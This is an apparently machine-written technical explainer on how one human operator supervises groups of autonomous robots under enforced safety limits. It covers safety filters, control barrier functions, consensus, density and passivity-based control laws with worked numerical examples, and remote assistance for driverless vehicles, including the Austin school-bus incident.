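# Human supervision of groups of autonomous robots under enforced safety limits

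## One operator, many robots, and limits that a machine enforces

One person supervising a group of autonomous robots directs them all but lets them handle the moment-to-moment steering. The supervisor cannot watch the gap between every pair of robots (ten robots make 45 pairs), so engineers often add software that checks each command against fixed safety limits and changes any command that would break one. Much of the research uses small laboratory robots, but drone operators and driverless-car companies now rely on related arrangements.

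In a simple example, an operator with a tablet controls ten small wheeled robots on a table. The operator draws a loop round the robots on a map and drags them to the far side. Planning software gives each robot a direction and a speed, but two of the robots have crossing paths and would collide at the planned speeds. Another program, which runs between the planner and the motors, checks whether the planned speeds would keep the robots at least 8 centimetres apart. As the two robots close in, the program slows and turns them just enough to maintain that distance, while the other eight drive on as planned.

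Researchers have built both parts of this system in laboratories: an interface for directing a group of robots and software that prevents collisions. *Improving Human Performance Using Mixed Granularity of Control in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (2019) describes an interface in which the operator circles robots with one finger to select them, then drags a virtual cube to where the group should go. The collision-avoidance software comes from the Robotarium, a facility at the Georgia Institute of Technology that lets outside researchers run their own programs on its robots over the internet. In *The Robotarium* (2016), Pickem, Glotfelter and colleagues had ten robots swap positions while the software enforced minimum distances between them. The software changes a user's commands only when a collision is imminent, substituting the safe speeds closest to those commanded. The robots travel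 at up to 10 centimetres a second, so two driving head-on need about 0.6 seconds to shrink a gap of 20 centimetres to 8. The server recomputes its commands more than 30 times a second, so it can adjust them about 18 times in that interval.

### Where the check sits

The operator states a goal, and a planner turns it into a motion for each robot, called the nominal command. A safety filter passes that command on if it is safe and otherwise replaces it, usually with the safe command closest to the original. The motors then carry out the filter's output. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes the same layout for aircraft and other machines, with a "desired" input entering the filter and an "actual" input leaving it. The filter works the same way whether the desired input comes from a person, a conventional autopilot or a neural network.

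In their opening case, a person is in that position. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. An automatic system rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up at less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *CoPlanVLM* (2026) describes a robot team with the full chain of planner, tracking program and filter. The planner, built on an AI model that takes in both images and text, lays out the paths. Ten times a second, the tracking program turns each path into a forward speed and a turning rate. The filter changes those two numbers if they would bring a point just ahead of the robot too close to its teammate or to the nearest obstacle on the map.

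Part of the appeal is that engineers can verify a small filter thoroughly and then change the planner as often as they like without repeating the verification. Hobbs and colleagues count this among the main benefits of the design.

Placing a filter next to the motors also has a drawback, because a filter there usually deals only with immediate motion. It can keep a car from hitting a wall but still let it drive into a closed district. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) therefore adds a check on the high-level command, testing whether the vehicle can still reach its checkpoints, stay out of restricted regions and keep within its remaining budget. Putting a filter at a separate point in the chain also does not make it independent of the planner. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of such defences, warns that a filter can fail together with the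 planner if both use the same corrupted camera stream or map.

### Three ways to divide the decisions

Under direct control, the operator decides where every robot goes and how fast, and only a filter, if there is one, can change those commands. Each added robot gives the operator more work, so fan-out (the number of robots one person can keep working effectively) stays low.

Under supervisory control, the robots steer themselves. Sheridan and Hennessy, in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, define it as the human activity of initiating, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically. A text from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) divides the job into planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing problems, intervening if necessary, and learning from experience. Of these tasks, only intervention resembles driving. With a group of robots,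 the operator chooses the goal and when to change it, and the robots work out their own spacing and how to avoid obstacles.

Kolling, Walker and colleagues (2015), in *Human Interaction with Robot Swarms*, found four ways in which an operator can steer a group of robots: switching between ready-made behaviours, changing a behaviour's settings, placing virtual markers in the environment, and guiding a few leaders that the rest follow. They rated these systems at 7 or higher on a common ten-point scale of automation, where 1 means that the human controls everything. Designers still rely largely on their own judgement to decide how much to leave to the operator. Steane, Oakes and colleagues, in *Human-Swarm Partnerships*, reviewed 55 papers on the human side of these systems and found very little design guidance.

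The remaining arrangement is help on request, the usual one for driverless cars and trucks. The vehicle's software drives and also determines when a person gets involved. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told US Senator Edward Markey that its staff give advice when a truck requests it, and that the truck acts on the advice only if it can do so safely. Waymo, the robotaxi company, gave the senator a similar account and added that its operators do not continuously monitor any vehicle. An operator who waits for requests will probably never learn of an error that the robot has not detected, whereas under supervisory control a person watching ten robots might notice it.

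Real systems mix the three. The tablet interface with the virtual cube also lets its operator move a single robot while the rest of its team pauses. Tesla's operators normally answer requests for help, but as a last resort they can drive a car remotely at low speed.

### What the limits cover

Most safety limits for robot groups and driverless vehicles belong to one of six kinds.

| Kind of limit | Example | What the check needs as input |
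|---|---|---|
| Separation | No two aircraft within 30 metres of each other, an example from Hobbs and colleagues | Positions and speeds |
| Boundary | The edge of the Robotarium's table, or a geofence round a drone's permitted area | Position and a stored map |
| Speed | 10 miles an hour for a Tesla under remote driving | The vehicle's own speed |
| Radio contact | Every drone in a team stays linked to the rest, directly or through others | Distances between drones |
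| Traffic rules | Stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing | What an object is and what state it is in |
| Permission | A person approves a driving choice outside the vehicle's pre-approved behaviour, as at the shuttle company May Mobility | Which choices need approval, and whether someone gave it |

Software can check separation, boundary and speed limits with arithmetic. In the aircraft example, it computes the distance between the two aircraft and subtracts 30 metres, and a negative result means a violation. Radio contact is harder to picture but just as computable. *Haptic Shared Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (Bernard, 2025) uses a single number, calculated from all the links in a team of drones, that stays above zero as long as no drone or subgroup has lost contact with the others.

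A useful safety filter must look ahead and act while the robot can still stop. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car traveling at 100 miles an hour, two feet from a wall. It has not hit the wall yet, but it can no longer brake in time.

School buses pose a different sort of problem, because a rule about them can apply only after something or someone has recognised the bus and seen that its signals are on. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US accident investigator, describes a case in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car without passengers stopped for a bus that was picking up children. Its software sent a remote operator the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The operator answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. There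 was no collision, so a separation check would have found nothing wrong.

Waymo's letter to Senator Markey, which his office released with Aurora's, describes a contrasting case. An operator suggested a path, but the car waited because a cyclist was about to enter it. Sensors can measure a cyclist's position and speed, so the software had its own grounds for waiting. In Austin, the question went to a person because the software had no settled answer, or at least needed a second opinion, and it then had little basis for contradicting the reply.

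Computed limits can also depend on recognition. A separation check needs to know how hard the other machine can brake, and so what kind of machine it is. If those inputs are wrong, the check can fail even when its arithmetic is right. In *Ontology-Compiled Control Barrier Functions for Heterogeneous Robot Teams*, Wu (2026) tested a filter, designed for certain classes of robot, in a simulated warehouse where people ignored the robots. Safety violations occurred in 89 to 100 percent of the episodes with classes that the design had not anticipated. Wu lists missing constraints and overestimated braking among the causes of such failures.

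### Enforced limits and mere instructions

A safety limit counts as enforced if a machine checks every command against it before the motors act, whoever gave the command. Any weaker limit is an instruction that the operator or the robot is expected to follow. Tesla describes its 10-mile-an-hour cap as an enforced maximum, so an operator who requests a higher speed should not get it. If the same cap appeared only in a training manual, it would be an instruction, even if every operator obeyed it.

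Descriptions of a system often don't make clear whether a limit is enforced or is only an instruction. In *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025), operators mark squares on a tablet map that the robots should avoid. If the robots' planner merely prefers other routes, the mark is an instruction. It becomes an enforced limit only if a later check blocks every command that would take a robot into a marked square.

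Some filters do not correct every robot in the group. *Can I join you?* (2026), on humanoid robots that rearrange themselves as a group, corrects only the autonomous robots and takes the movement of the human-controlled one as given, so it calls its filter a safety intervention rather than a guarantee. Even the Robotarium lets users switch the filter off if their programs score well enough in advance simulations, and the scoring tolerates minor collisions.

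Driverless-car companies promise something close to enforcement. All seven that Senator Edward J. Markey questioned said their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice from a remote operator. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Markey's office, reports these answers and cites the Austin bus as a reason to doubt them. The promise may well hold when the advice would steer a car into a visible obstacle, but the Austin case suggests that it does not hold when the operator gives a wrong answer about what the obstacle is.

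### Four things "maintained" can mean

When a laboratory or company reports that a safety limit was "maintained", it may mean any of four things, and evidence for one does not establish the others.

A limit may be mathematically proven to be unbreakable. *A Capability-Aware Backup-Recoverability Filter for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Navigation* (2026) gives such a proof for a filter that preserves the separation between every pair of robots at every control update, "under the stated conditions". Many such proofs use control barrier functions, which turn a limit into a condition on how fast a robot may approach it. A proof covers every situation that its mathematical model allows, including untried ones, which no amount of testing can do. But it applies only to the model. The model behind the Robotarium's filter assumes that each robot reaches any commanded velocity instantly, which real wheels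 cannot do. Hobbs and colleagues note that the guarantee no longer holds when a machine departs significantly from its model.

A safety claim may also be based on a number of trials without violations. Such trials include the delays and errors of real or simulated machines, but they can't guarantee the result of the next trial. A standard rule of thumb in statistics puts the highest plausible failure rate after N independent trials without a violation at about 3 divided by N. Fifty such trials, the number of simulations behind each Robotarium safety score, would still be compatible with a failure rate of nearly 6 percent. The figure applies only to conditions like those of the trials. A filter could pass every test with familiar robots and fail with unfamiliar ones, as Wu's results show.

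A third kind of claim gives a rate per mile or per flight hour. Waymo reports in its letter that, over 127 million miles, its cars had 90 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse than human drivers had in the same areas. A rate measures how often bad events happen, so it depends on which events are counted. A crash rate leaves out the car that passed the school bus in Austin, because that car did not crash. Very low rates are also impractical to verify by direct testing. Commercial aviation requires protection against any failure more likely than one in a billion flight hours. By the same rule of thumb, showing that rate through trials alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft.

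The weakest claim is that nobody knows of an incident, because its value depends on who was looking. The bus in Austin carried cameras that photograph passing vehicles, and the federal inquiry into Waymo and school buses followed a media report about a car in Atlanta, according to School Transportation News' *NHTSA Investigates Autonomous Waymo Rides After Illegal School Bus Passing*. Waymo later changed its software. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the US car-safety regulator opened a new inquiry in November 2026 into whether the change had worked, because most of the incidents had occurred after Waymo called the fix complete. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026). But a citation requires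 a camera or a police officer at the right stop, and the months since March include the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

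## Theory: how one person's command moves a whole group

An operator can move one joystick or draw one line at a time, but ten wheeled robots need twenty numbers many times a second, a forward speed and a turning rate for each robot. Group control uses a rule to expand the operator's input into commands for every robot. That rule determines how much work each extra robot adds for the operator and which movements the operator can no longer command.

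### Pulling a group along by its leader

Many leader-based methods build on the consensus law. Each robot moves towards its neighbours, meaning the robots whose positions it can sense or receive by radio:

uᵢ = Σⱼ (pⱼ − pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the position of robot i, uᵢ is its velocity, and the sum runs over its neighbours j. Suppose three robots stand on a straight track at 0, 2 and 7 metres. The middle robot exchanges position data with the other two, which do not communicate with each other. The law gives the first robot a velocity of 2 − 0 = 2 metres a second, the middle one (0 − 2) + (7 − 2) = 3, and the last one 2 − 7 = −5. A tenth of a second later they are at 0.2, 2.3 and 6.5 metres. Their average position is still 3 metres, because each pair of neighbours adds equal and opposite terms to their velocities, and all three eventually gather there.

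Bernard sets out the standard proof that this works for any connected group. The proof tracks half the sum of the squared distances between neighbours, which in the example is 14.5 at the start and about 11 after a tenth of a second. Under the consensus law, this quantity keeps falling until all the robots share one position. How fast it falls depends on the same number that Bernard uses to tell whether a drone team is still in contact. If the team splits, each part gathers at its own point.

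Nobody wants robots piled up at one point, so designers give each robot a slot in a formation and apply the law to xᵢ, the robot's displacement from its slot. The operator comes in through one extra term at the leader:

u₁ = Σⱼ (xⱼ − x₁) + h

Suppose the three robots are in single file, half a metre apart, and the operator's joystick sets h to 0.3 metres a second. The group settles at only 0.1 metres a second because the command to one robot is averaged over all three. The gaps also stretch, to 0.7 metres behind the leader and 0.6 behind the middle robot, because a follower moves only while it lags. In a file of ten, the same command yields 0.03 metres a second. If the leader does not respond to its followers, all ten reach 0.3 metres a second, but the gap behind the leader grows by 2.7 metres. Engineers can shorten these lags by strengthening the pull between robots, as far as the motors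 and radio delays allow.

The operator therefore steers only one robot, however large the group, and influences the others indirectly as each robot pulls on its neighbours. According to Kolling and colleagues, continuous steering of this kind takes more training and attention than occasional commands, and it needs a fast communication link. The followers don't need to know which robot leads, but in the studies Kolling and colleagues reviewed, operators had better control when followers could recognise the leader. When sensing was poor, however, unmarked leaders that only biased the average motion of their neighbours worked better.

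Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *HI-GVF*, spare the operator the continuous driving. The operator draws a path with a mouse, a finger or an eye tracker, and picks one robot for the path to influence. Software describes the path as the points where some function f equals zero, then computes a guiding vector field, which is an arrow for every point on the map:

X = γE∇f − kf∇f

The gradient ∇f points in the direction in which f grows fastest. E turns it by 90 degrees, so the first term points along the path, and γ (either 1 or −1) sets the direction of travel. The second term pulls the robot back to the path with a strength set by k. For a circle of radius 2, f = x² + y² − 4. At the point (3, 0), f is 5 and ∇f is (6, 0), so with γ = 1 and k = 0.1 the arrow is (−3, 6), which points inward and counterclockwise. On the circle, f is 0, so the second term vanishes.

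The other robots never receive the path. Every robot repeatedly blends the direction of its own chosen target with its neighbours' blended directions, and only the selected robot adds the operator's arrow. The followers therefore keep their own targets, unlike in a plain leader scheme. Zhu and colleagues prove that this arrangement is input-to-state stable, meaning that bounded inputs from the person and from the robots' own targets can cause only a bounded error in the formation. In a simulated fire with three robots, an operator who redirected them to a bigger blaze behind an obstacle cut the burnt area by about 6 percent. Zhu and colleagues designed this one scenario so that a person's wider view would help.

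### Steering the centre and the size

The operator can steer the group's average position, (p₁ + … + p_N)/N, instead of driving one robot. If every robot adds the same velocity, the centre moves at that velocity and the distances between robots stay the same. To turn the group, each robot adds a sideways velocity proportional to its distance from the centre, so a drone 10 metres out must fly at 2 metres a second when the group turns at 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) a second. To change the group's size, Bernard has every drone move outwards or inwards at the same speed. If the drones move inwards at half a metre a second, one that starts 1 metre from the centre reaches it after two seconds, while one that starts 3 metres out still has 2 metres to go.

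Bernard's operator does all this with a handle that moves and rotates along six axes. The group has seven motions (three shifts, three turns and the change of size), so a button switches between tilting the group and resizing it. In a demonstration with eight simulated drones, each drone had four velocities to set, three for movement and one for the direction it faced. The operator could determine at most six of the resulting 32 numbers at a time. The controller splits its own corrections into the part that the operator's motions could produce and the remainder that they could not, such as turning a single drone to face its neighbour. It always sends the remainder straight to the drones.

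A leader scheme needs a link from the operator to only one robot. Centre control needs more communication, because a ground station must have every drone's position to compute the average. Bernard also offers a compromise between the two, in which the operator moves a virtual point that pulls a chosen subset of drones like a spring until they are a fixed minimum distance from it.

Bernard argues that under both leader control and centre control, the team stays stable for any bounded command from the operator unless the drones line up perfectly, which is possible but has zero probability.

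### Painting a density

An operator may want more robots where more is happening, without caring what formation they take. The operator then paints a density φ on a map, high where robots are most needed and low elsewhere, and the robots spread out to match it. In *Multi-Robot Control Using Time-Varying Density Functions*, Lee and Egerstedt (2014) recommend this approach for large teams because the command is the same for five robots as for fifty.

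The software first divides the map into Voronoi cells. Robot i's cell, Vᵢ, contains every point that is closer to it than to any other robot. The quality of the coverage is then a cost, the lower the better:

H = Σᵢ ∫ ‖q − pᵢ‖² φ(q) dq, with each integral taken over the cell Vᵢ

A point q adds a lot to the cost if it is important and its nearest robot is far away. To bring H down, each robot heads for cᵢ, the centre of mass of its own cell, with the painted density as the mass. This is Lloyd's algorithm in continuous form:

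uᵢ = −k(pᵢ − cᵢ)

Suppose two robots stand at 1 and 5 metres in a 12-metre corridor painted with a uniform density. The border between their cells lies at 3 metres, so the cells' centres of mass are at 1.5 and 7.5. When the robots move there, the border shifts to 4.5 and the centres of mass to 2.25 and 8.25. With each repetition the robots get closer to 3 and 9 metres, which splits the corridor evenly. The proof follows the same pattern as for consensus. H falls at the rate 2kΣmᵢ‖pᵢ − cᵢ‖², where mᵢ is the mass of the cell, until every robot sits at its own centre of mass. That arrangement need not be the best one. Lee and Egerstedt note that, under the same density, two robots can settle in several such arrangements with different values of H.

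The proof breaks down when the operator repaints the map while the robots are moving. H then also changes because φ changes, and a quick enough brush can push it up faster than the robots bring it down. Lee and Egerstedt (joined by Diaz-Mercado for the journal version) therefore add a term that anticipates the change:

u = (I − ∂c/∂p)⁻¹ (−k(p − c) + ∂c/∂t)

The term ∂c/∂t is the speed at which the centres of mass drift because of the repainting. The matrix ∂c/∂p accounts for how a robot's movement shifts the cell borders, which in turn shifts its own and its neighbours' centres of mass. In the corridor, a robot that moves 1 metre shifts both centres by 25 centimetres. They prove that robots that start at their centres of mass stay there while the density moves, as long as the matrix inverse exists.

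That condition is restrictive. A log-concave density, such as a single bell-shaped hill, satisfies it, but two fingers on a touchscreen already make two hills. Computing the inverse also takes information from the whole team. Lee and Egerstedt avoid both problems by replacing the inverse with I + ∂c/∂p, which always exists and needs data only from adjacent robots, but the theorem does not cover this shortcut. It did well in their simulations. With one test density, the total cost was 309.8, compared with 306.4 for the full version and 316.7 when the robots used no data on how their neighbours' cells affected their own. *Safe, Remote-Access Swarm Robotics Research on the Robotarium* describes the method on real machines. In that 2016 work, twelve small robots covered a density that followed the operator's fingers, while an overhead projector displayed it on the table in front of them.

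More than a decade later, Keene, Manzie and colleagues (2026) say in *Time-Varying Coverage via Diffeomorphic Coverage Control* that there is still no controller that scales to large teams, runs on local information and guarantees stability for any moving density. They solve a special case, in which the moving density is a known, smooth warping of a fixed one. Each robot undoes the warp, runs Lloyd's algorithm on the fixed map and carries the resulting motion back through the warp. An operator who drags, stretches or rotates a painted patch supplies such a warp. A new brushstroke generally does not, and Keene and colleagues acknowledge that reconstructing a warp from the density alone can be hard.

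Robots can also match a density through the time they spend in each area. In *A Game Benchmark for Real-Time Human-Swarm Control* (Meyer, Pinosky and colleagues, 2022), players paint areas that attract or repel their simulated robots. The robots keep moving, and over time they visit each area in proportion to the density painted there. The same drawing worked for 6, 12 and 24 robots. Team sizes change constantly because players capture each other's robots, and a captured robot follows its new team's latest drawing.

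### Choosing a behaviour, or describing one

With a library of behaviours, the operator picks one from a menu (gather, spread out, flock) and the robots run the corresponding program until the next choice. The group's state x changes at the rate f_σ(x), where σ is the number of the chosen program and the only thing the operator sets. A "play" is such a behaviour with a few blanks to fill in, such as which building to surround. The US military's OFFSET exercises also used this term. Kolling and colleagues compare the operator to a switch. They report that untrained operators did better on a foraging task when they chose behaviours from a list than when they placed beacons on the map that triggered the same behaviours in nearby robots.

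Each program in the library may come with its own proof, as consensus and Lloyd's algorithm do, but those proofs do not cover switching between programs. Alternating between two stable programs can make the group unstable if the operator switches at the wrong moments. A flock that receives a new heading before it has closed up may break apart. Kolling and colleagues call the benefit of waiting "neglect benevolence", and cite a target search in which operators who issued frequent commands did worse than those who let the group settle. For groups governed by linear equations, researchers have proved that the effect exists and found a way to compute the best moment for the next command.

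An operator can also give instructions in ordinary language and have an AI model write the plan, much as the model in CoPlanVLM lays out the robots' paths. Lloyd's algorithm and the consensus law need a numerical goal, so a language model has to turn a phrase such as "keep a few robots near the door" into numbers, for example three robots within five metres. The theorems about coverage and consensus apply only to how the robots carry out the plan, and cannot establish whether the plan matches what the operator meant.

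The damage a misunderstood command can do depends on what the model is allowed to write. If the model can only choose a play and set its parameters, the worst outcome is a familiar behaviour in the wrong place. If it can write waypoints or program code freely, it can make a far wider range of mistakes. Giving a command to fifty robots takes no longer than giving it to five, but an operator who wants to check the plan before approving it has more to read.

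### Passivity: keeping hand and robots from shaking each other

Some devices push back. The handle presses on the operator's hand when the robots meet resistance, the hand reacts, the robots respond, and the loop can start to oscillate, much as a microphone howls when it is too close to its loudspeaker. The usual protection is an argument about energy. *Passivity-based control for haptic teleoperation of a legged manipulator* gives the textbook definition: a system with input u and output y is passive if it has a stored energy S, never negative, such that

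S(t) − S(0) ≤ ∫ u·y ds, integrated from time 0 to t

If u is a force and y a velocity, then u·y is the power flowing in. A passive system can never give out more energy than it held at the start plus what it has received since. A spring is passive, but a motor with a battery may not be. If the connection between two passive systems adds no energy, the pair is also passive, so nothing supplies the energy for an oscillation between them to grow. Designers therefore make the robots and the handle passive, assume that the person is too, and conclude that the whole loop is stable.

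A group that changes its links can violate this without anyone noticing. Suppose that the software joins two drones by a virtual spring of 10 newtons per metre, drops the link when the spring is stretched by 0.2 metres, and restores it when the drones are 0.3 metres further apart. The stored energy has risen from 0.2 to 1.25 joules, although no work was done against the spring. One remedy is an energy tank, which keeps a running total of the energy that damping has removed. The software restores the link only if the tank holds enough to supply the extra 1.05 joules. In *Bilateral teleoperation of groups of mobile robots with time-varying topology*, Franchi, Secchi and colleagues (2012) proved stability for groups whose members split off and rejoin at any time, and tested the design with four quadrotors.

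The assumption that the operator is passive is harder to defend. An operator who resists the handle's motion takes energy out of it, but if the same resistance comes half an oscillation late, the handle is already moving the other way and the push adds energy. In *Passivity-Based Control of Human-Robotic Networks with Inter-Robot Communication Delays and Experimental Verification* (2017), Hatanaka and colleagues proved that a robot network is passive and, assuming a passive human, that its positions synchronise. *Passivity-based Semi-autonomous Rotational Motion Navigation for Rigid-body Networks* (2026) makes the same assumption, then examines it by fitting mathematical models to people who steered simulated robots. Whether the fitted operator counted as passive was sensitive to the choice of parameters. The paper concludes that designs should allow for people who fall short of passivity.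 Until they do, the stability proof covers only passive operators, and nobody can be sure that a given operator is passive.

Force feedback can also let the operator override an automatic correction. When Bernard switches it on in leader mode, the leader follows only the operator's command, and the correction that would have kept it in contact with the team goes to the handle as a force. That force has a maximum, so an operator who pushes hard enough can overcome it. The other drones still correct their own positions and can follow the leader. With the virtual point, a tenth of the correction reaches the selected drones whatever the operator does.

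### Effort and control

Kolling and colleagues classify systems by how the operator's effort grows with the number of robots, n. If each robot works independently and needs its own attention, effort grows in proportion to n. If the robots depend on each other but cannot coordinate by themselves, as when several of them push one box, effort grows faster than n. If one command controls the whole group, effort stays constant. The methods above are all meant to keep effort constant, but it rises once the operator has to split the group and command the parts separately.

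| Method | What the operator handles | What makes effort grow | What the operator gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | A joystick for one robot | Longer lags down the chain | Where each follower goes |
| Drawn path | A line and a choice of robot | New paths as the task changes | The route of every other robot |
| Centre and size | A handle with six axes | Separate subgroups | Any movement of a single robot relative to the rest |
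| Density | Paint on a map | Frequent repainting | Which robot goes where |
| Behaviour library | A menu | Separate subgroups, and judging when to switch | Anything that is not in the library |
| Ordinary language | A typed or spoken sentence | Checking the plan | The exact meaning of the command |

Keeping the operator's effort constant partly depends on giving the operator less information. In one foraging test that Kolling and colleagues describe, operators who received only the group's centre and average heading did about as well as those who received every robot's position. Such a summary is also better suited to a slow radio link. But it doesn't show the operator when one robot is stuck or straying, so the robots must detect this themselves.

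An operator can have too much influence over a swarm or too little. In *Human-Swarm Interaction as Shared Control*, Crandall, Anderson and colleagues (2017) simulated 100 robots that chose a new base the way honeybees choose a nest, with no operator. In the easiest of ten environments, 99.5 percent settled on the best site. In the hardest, only 3.3 percent did, because an adequate site was close by and there were traps and obstacles on the way to the best one. An operator with a beacon could help there. If the beacon is too strong, the robots search only around it and are misled by any mistake the operator has made about the terrain, whereas with too weak a beacon they may settle in an area the operator knows to be dangerous. Crandall and colleagues expect a swarm's tolerance of faults to fall as the operator's influence rises, but their curves for this are hypothetical.

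### Why a stable group can still collide

A stability proof shows that errors shrink or stay bounded. This does not guarantee a separation limit, which must hold for every pair of robots at every moment, because a bounded error can be larger than the gap between two robots. In the file of three robots half a metre apart, if the operator pulls the joystick back to −0.75 metres a second, all the proof's assumptions still hold and the group settles into a steady reverse at 0.25 metres a second, as the theory predicts. However, the predicted gap between the leader and the robot behind it is zero, so real robots would collide before reaching it because they have physical size.

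Density control keeps mathematical points apart, because each robot heads for a point inside its own cell and the cells do not overlap. But robots have width, and a narrow peak in the painted density can draw twelve of them into a space that holds five. Meyer and colleagues avoid this problem by assigning each simulated robot its own altitude for the whole game, which wheeled robots cannot do. Passivity alone does not prevent collisions either, because a crash uses up kinetic energy and so can occur without violating the energy inequality.

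Designers can build in collision avoidance by adding a virtual energy store that grows without limit as two robots approach contact. If the total energy is bounded, the robots can never touch. In *Bilateral Teleoperation of Groups of UAVs with Decentralized Connectivity Maintenance*, Robuffo Giordano, Franchi and colleagues report a passivity-based design for drones that prevents collisions and keeps the group connected. The added repulsion provides the protection in such a design, but it requires unlimited force near contact, which no motor can supply.

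Zhu and colleagues treat formation keeping and collision avoidance separately. They note that holding a formation does not guarantee that robots will not collide, so they pass every blended velocity through a safety filter. The filter weakens their earlier result about the formation, because avoiding obstacles may keep it from converging. Robots can also end up in deadlock, safe but unable to move. To free them, Zhu and colleagues temporarily increase the operator's influence, and the filter still checks the resulting velocities.

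## Theory: proofs that a safety limit holds, and what they assume

A control barrier function can guarantee that robots stay separated, which a stability proof does not. The function is non-negative throughout the safe set, the set of states in which the robots break no limit, and the rate at which it may decrease shrinks to zero at the set's edge. For two robots that must keep a minimum distance apart, the proof takes a few lines of algebra.

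### Two robots and one inequality

Take two robots that follow velocity commands exactly. Robot i is at position pᵢ and moves at velocity uᵢ, and the safety limit is that the two centres stay at least a distance D apart. The barrier function is

h = ‖pᵢ − pⱼ‖² − D²

It is positive while the robots are further apart than D, zero at the limit and negative once they have broken it. Its rate of change is

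dh/dt = 2(pᵢ − pⱼ)·(uᵢ − uⱼ)

which is negative when the robots approach each other. The filter that Pickem and colleagues describe allows only velocities that satisfy

2(pᵢ − pⱼ)·(uᵢ − uⱼ) + γh ≥ 0

where γ is a positive constant that the designer chooses. So h may fall, but never faster than γh, and at the limit itself it may not fall at all.

To see why h never becomes negative, multiply it by e^(γt). The product changes at the rate e^(γt)(dh/dt + γh), and the bracket is exactly the quantity that the filter keeps at or above zero. The product therefore never drops below its starting value h(0), which gives

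h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−γt)

The right-hand side shrinks but never reaches zero, so robots that start further apart than D stay further apart than D. The argument does not use the nominal commands, so the result holds whichever way an operator pushes the joystick.

For two robots driving straight at each other from a distance d, the inequality becomes a cap on their closing speed:

closing speed ≤ γ(d² − D²)/(2d)

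Suppose the two robots are 1 metre apart, D is 0.2 metres, γ is 1 per second, and the planner commands each robot to approach the other at 0.5 metres a second. Then h is 1 − 0.04 = 0.96 and the cap is 0.48, so the filter cuts the closing speed from 1 metre a second to 0.48, or 0.24 for each robot. When they are 0.5 metres apart, h is 0.21 and the closing speed is capped at 0.21 metres a second. If the planner keeps commanding the same approach speed, the gap is 0.63 metres after one second, 0.30 after three and just under 0.22 after five.

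γ determines how early the filter starts to slow the robots. If two robots are closing at 1 metre a second, it starts when they are 2 metres apart with γ at 1, and 32 centimetres apart with γ at 10. The proof is the same for both values, but the filter depends much more on good brakes and fresh data when γ is 10.

### Choosing the nearest safe command

If ûᵢ is the nominal velocity of robot i, the filter finds the nearest safe command by minimising

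Σᵢ ‖uᵢ − ûᵢ‖²

subject to one inequality for each pair. Mathematicians call this a quadratic program, because the quantity to minimise is a sum of squares and the constraints are linear. At any given moment the positions are fixed numbers, so each inequality cuts the space of possible commands in two along a flat boundary and rules out one side. The solver picks the point in the remaining part that lies nearest to the nominal command.

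In the example, the nominal closing speed is 0.52 metres a second too high. The filter slows each robot by 0.26 because that gives a sum of squares of 0.135, while slowing only one robot would give 0.27. The same rule can surprise an operator when one robot is supposed to stand still. If the other approaches it at 0.8 metres a second, the filter slows the approaching robot to 0.64 and makes the parked one back away at 0.16. The filter does not change sideways motion, since only velocity along the line between the robots changes their distance at that moment.

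For robots that obey velocity commands, this program always has a solution as long as no robot has broken a limit yet. *Nested Field-of-View Barriers for Teleoperated Multi-Robot Relay Chains* (Vangasse, Cruz and colleagues, 2026) points out that zero velocity then satisfies every constraint, so the robots can always stop. This fallback only helps if they can stop immediately.

### Robots that need room to stop

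In the earlier example of the late filter, γ is 10 and the robots are closing at 1 metre a second. The filter first acts when they are 12 centimetres from the limit. If each robot can brake at no more than 0.5 metres per second squared, they need 50 centimetres to stop closing, so they cross the limit while still closing at 0.87 metres a second.

Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2017), in *Safety Barrier Certificates for Collisions-Free Multirobot Systems*, therefore put the brakes into the barrier function. Let c be the closing speed, and αᵢ and αⱼ the strongest braking that each robot can manage. Braking together, they stop approaching each other after a distance of c²/(2(αᵢ + αⱼ)), which must fit into the gap d − D. Rearranged, this gives

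h = √(2(αᵢ + αⱼ)(d − D)) − c

The square root is the highest closing speed from which the pair can still stop in time. For the robots above, it is 1.26 metres a second at a distance of 1 metre and 0.77 metres a second at half a metre. Two robots that pass each other side by side may go faster, because the limit applies only to the closing part of their relative velocity.

The filter now chooses accelerations, and h may fall no faster than γh³. As before, the proof holds because a quantity falling at exactly that rate approaches zero without reaching it. Wang and his co-authors call the resulting set of inequalities safety barrier certificates. At the edge, where h is zero, the inequality requires both robots to brake with full force. A pair of robots can do that, but a robot caught between two others may be unable to brake with full force for both.

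Quadrotors need a further extension because they have to tilt before they can move sideways. *Safe Certificate-Based Maneuvers for Teams of Quadrotors Using Differential Flatness* (Wang, Ames and Egerstedt, 2017) develops certificates for this motion and tests them on five quadrotors.

### Sharing the constraint between neighbours

One computer can solve the program for the whole team, but it needs data from every robot and takes longer as the team grows. On the laptop that Wang and colleagues used for the ground-robot certificates, solving a joint program for 100 robots took 238 milliseconds, which allows only about four updates a second.

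The alternative is to split each pair's inequality into two, one for each robot. In the first example, each robot limits its own speed towards the other to half the cap, 0.24 metres a second at a distance of 1 metre. If both robots obey their limits, the two inequalities add up to the original one and the proof still holds. Each robot then solves a program with only two unknowns. With 100 robots, this took 8 milliseconds.

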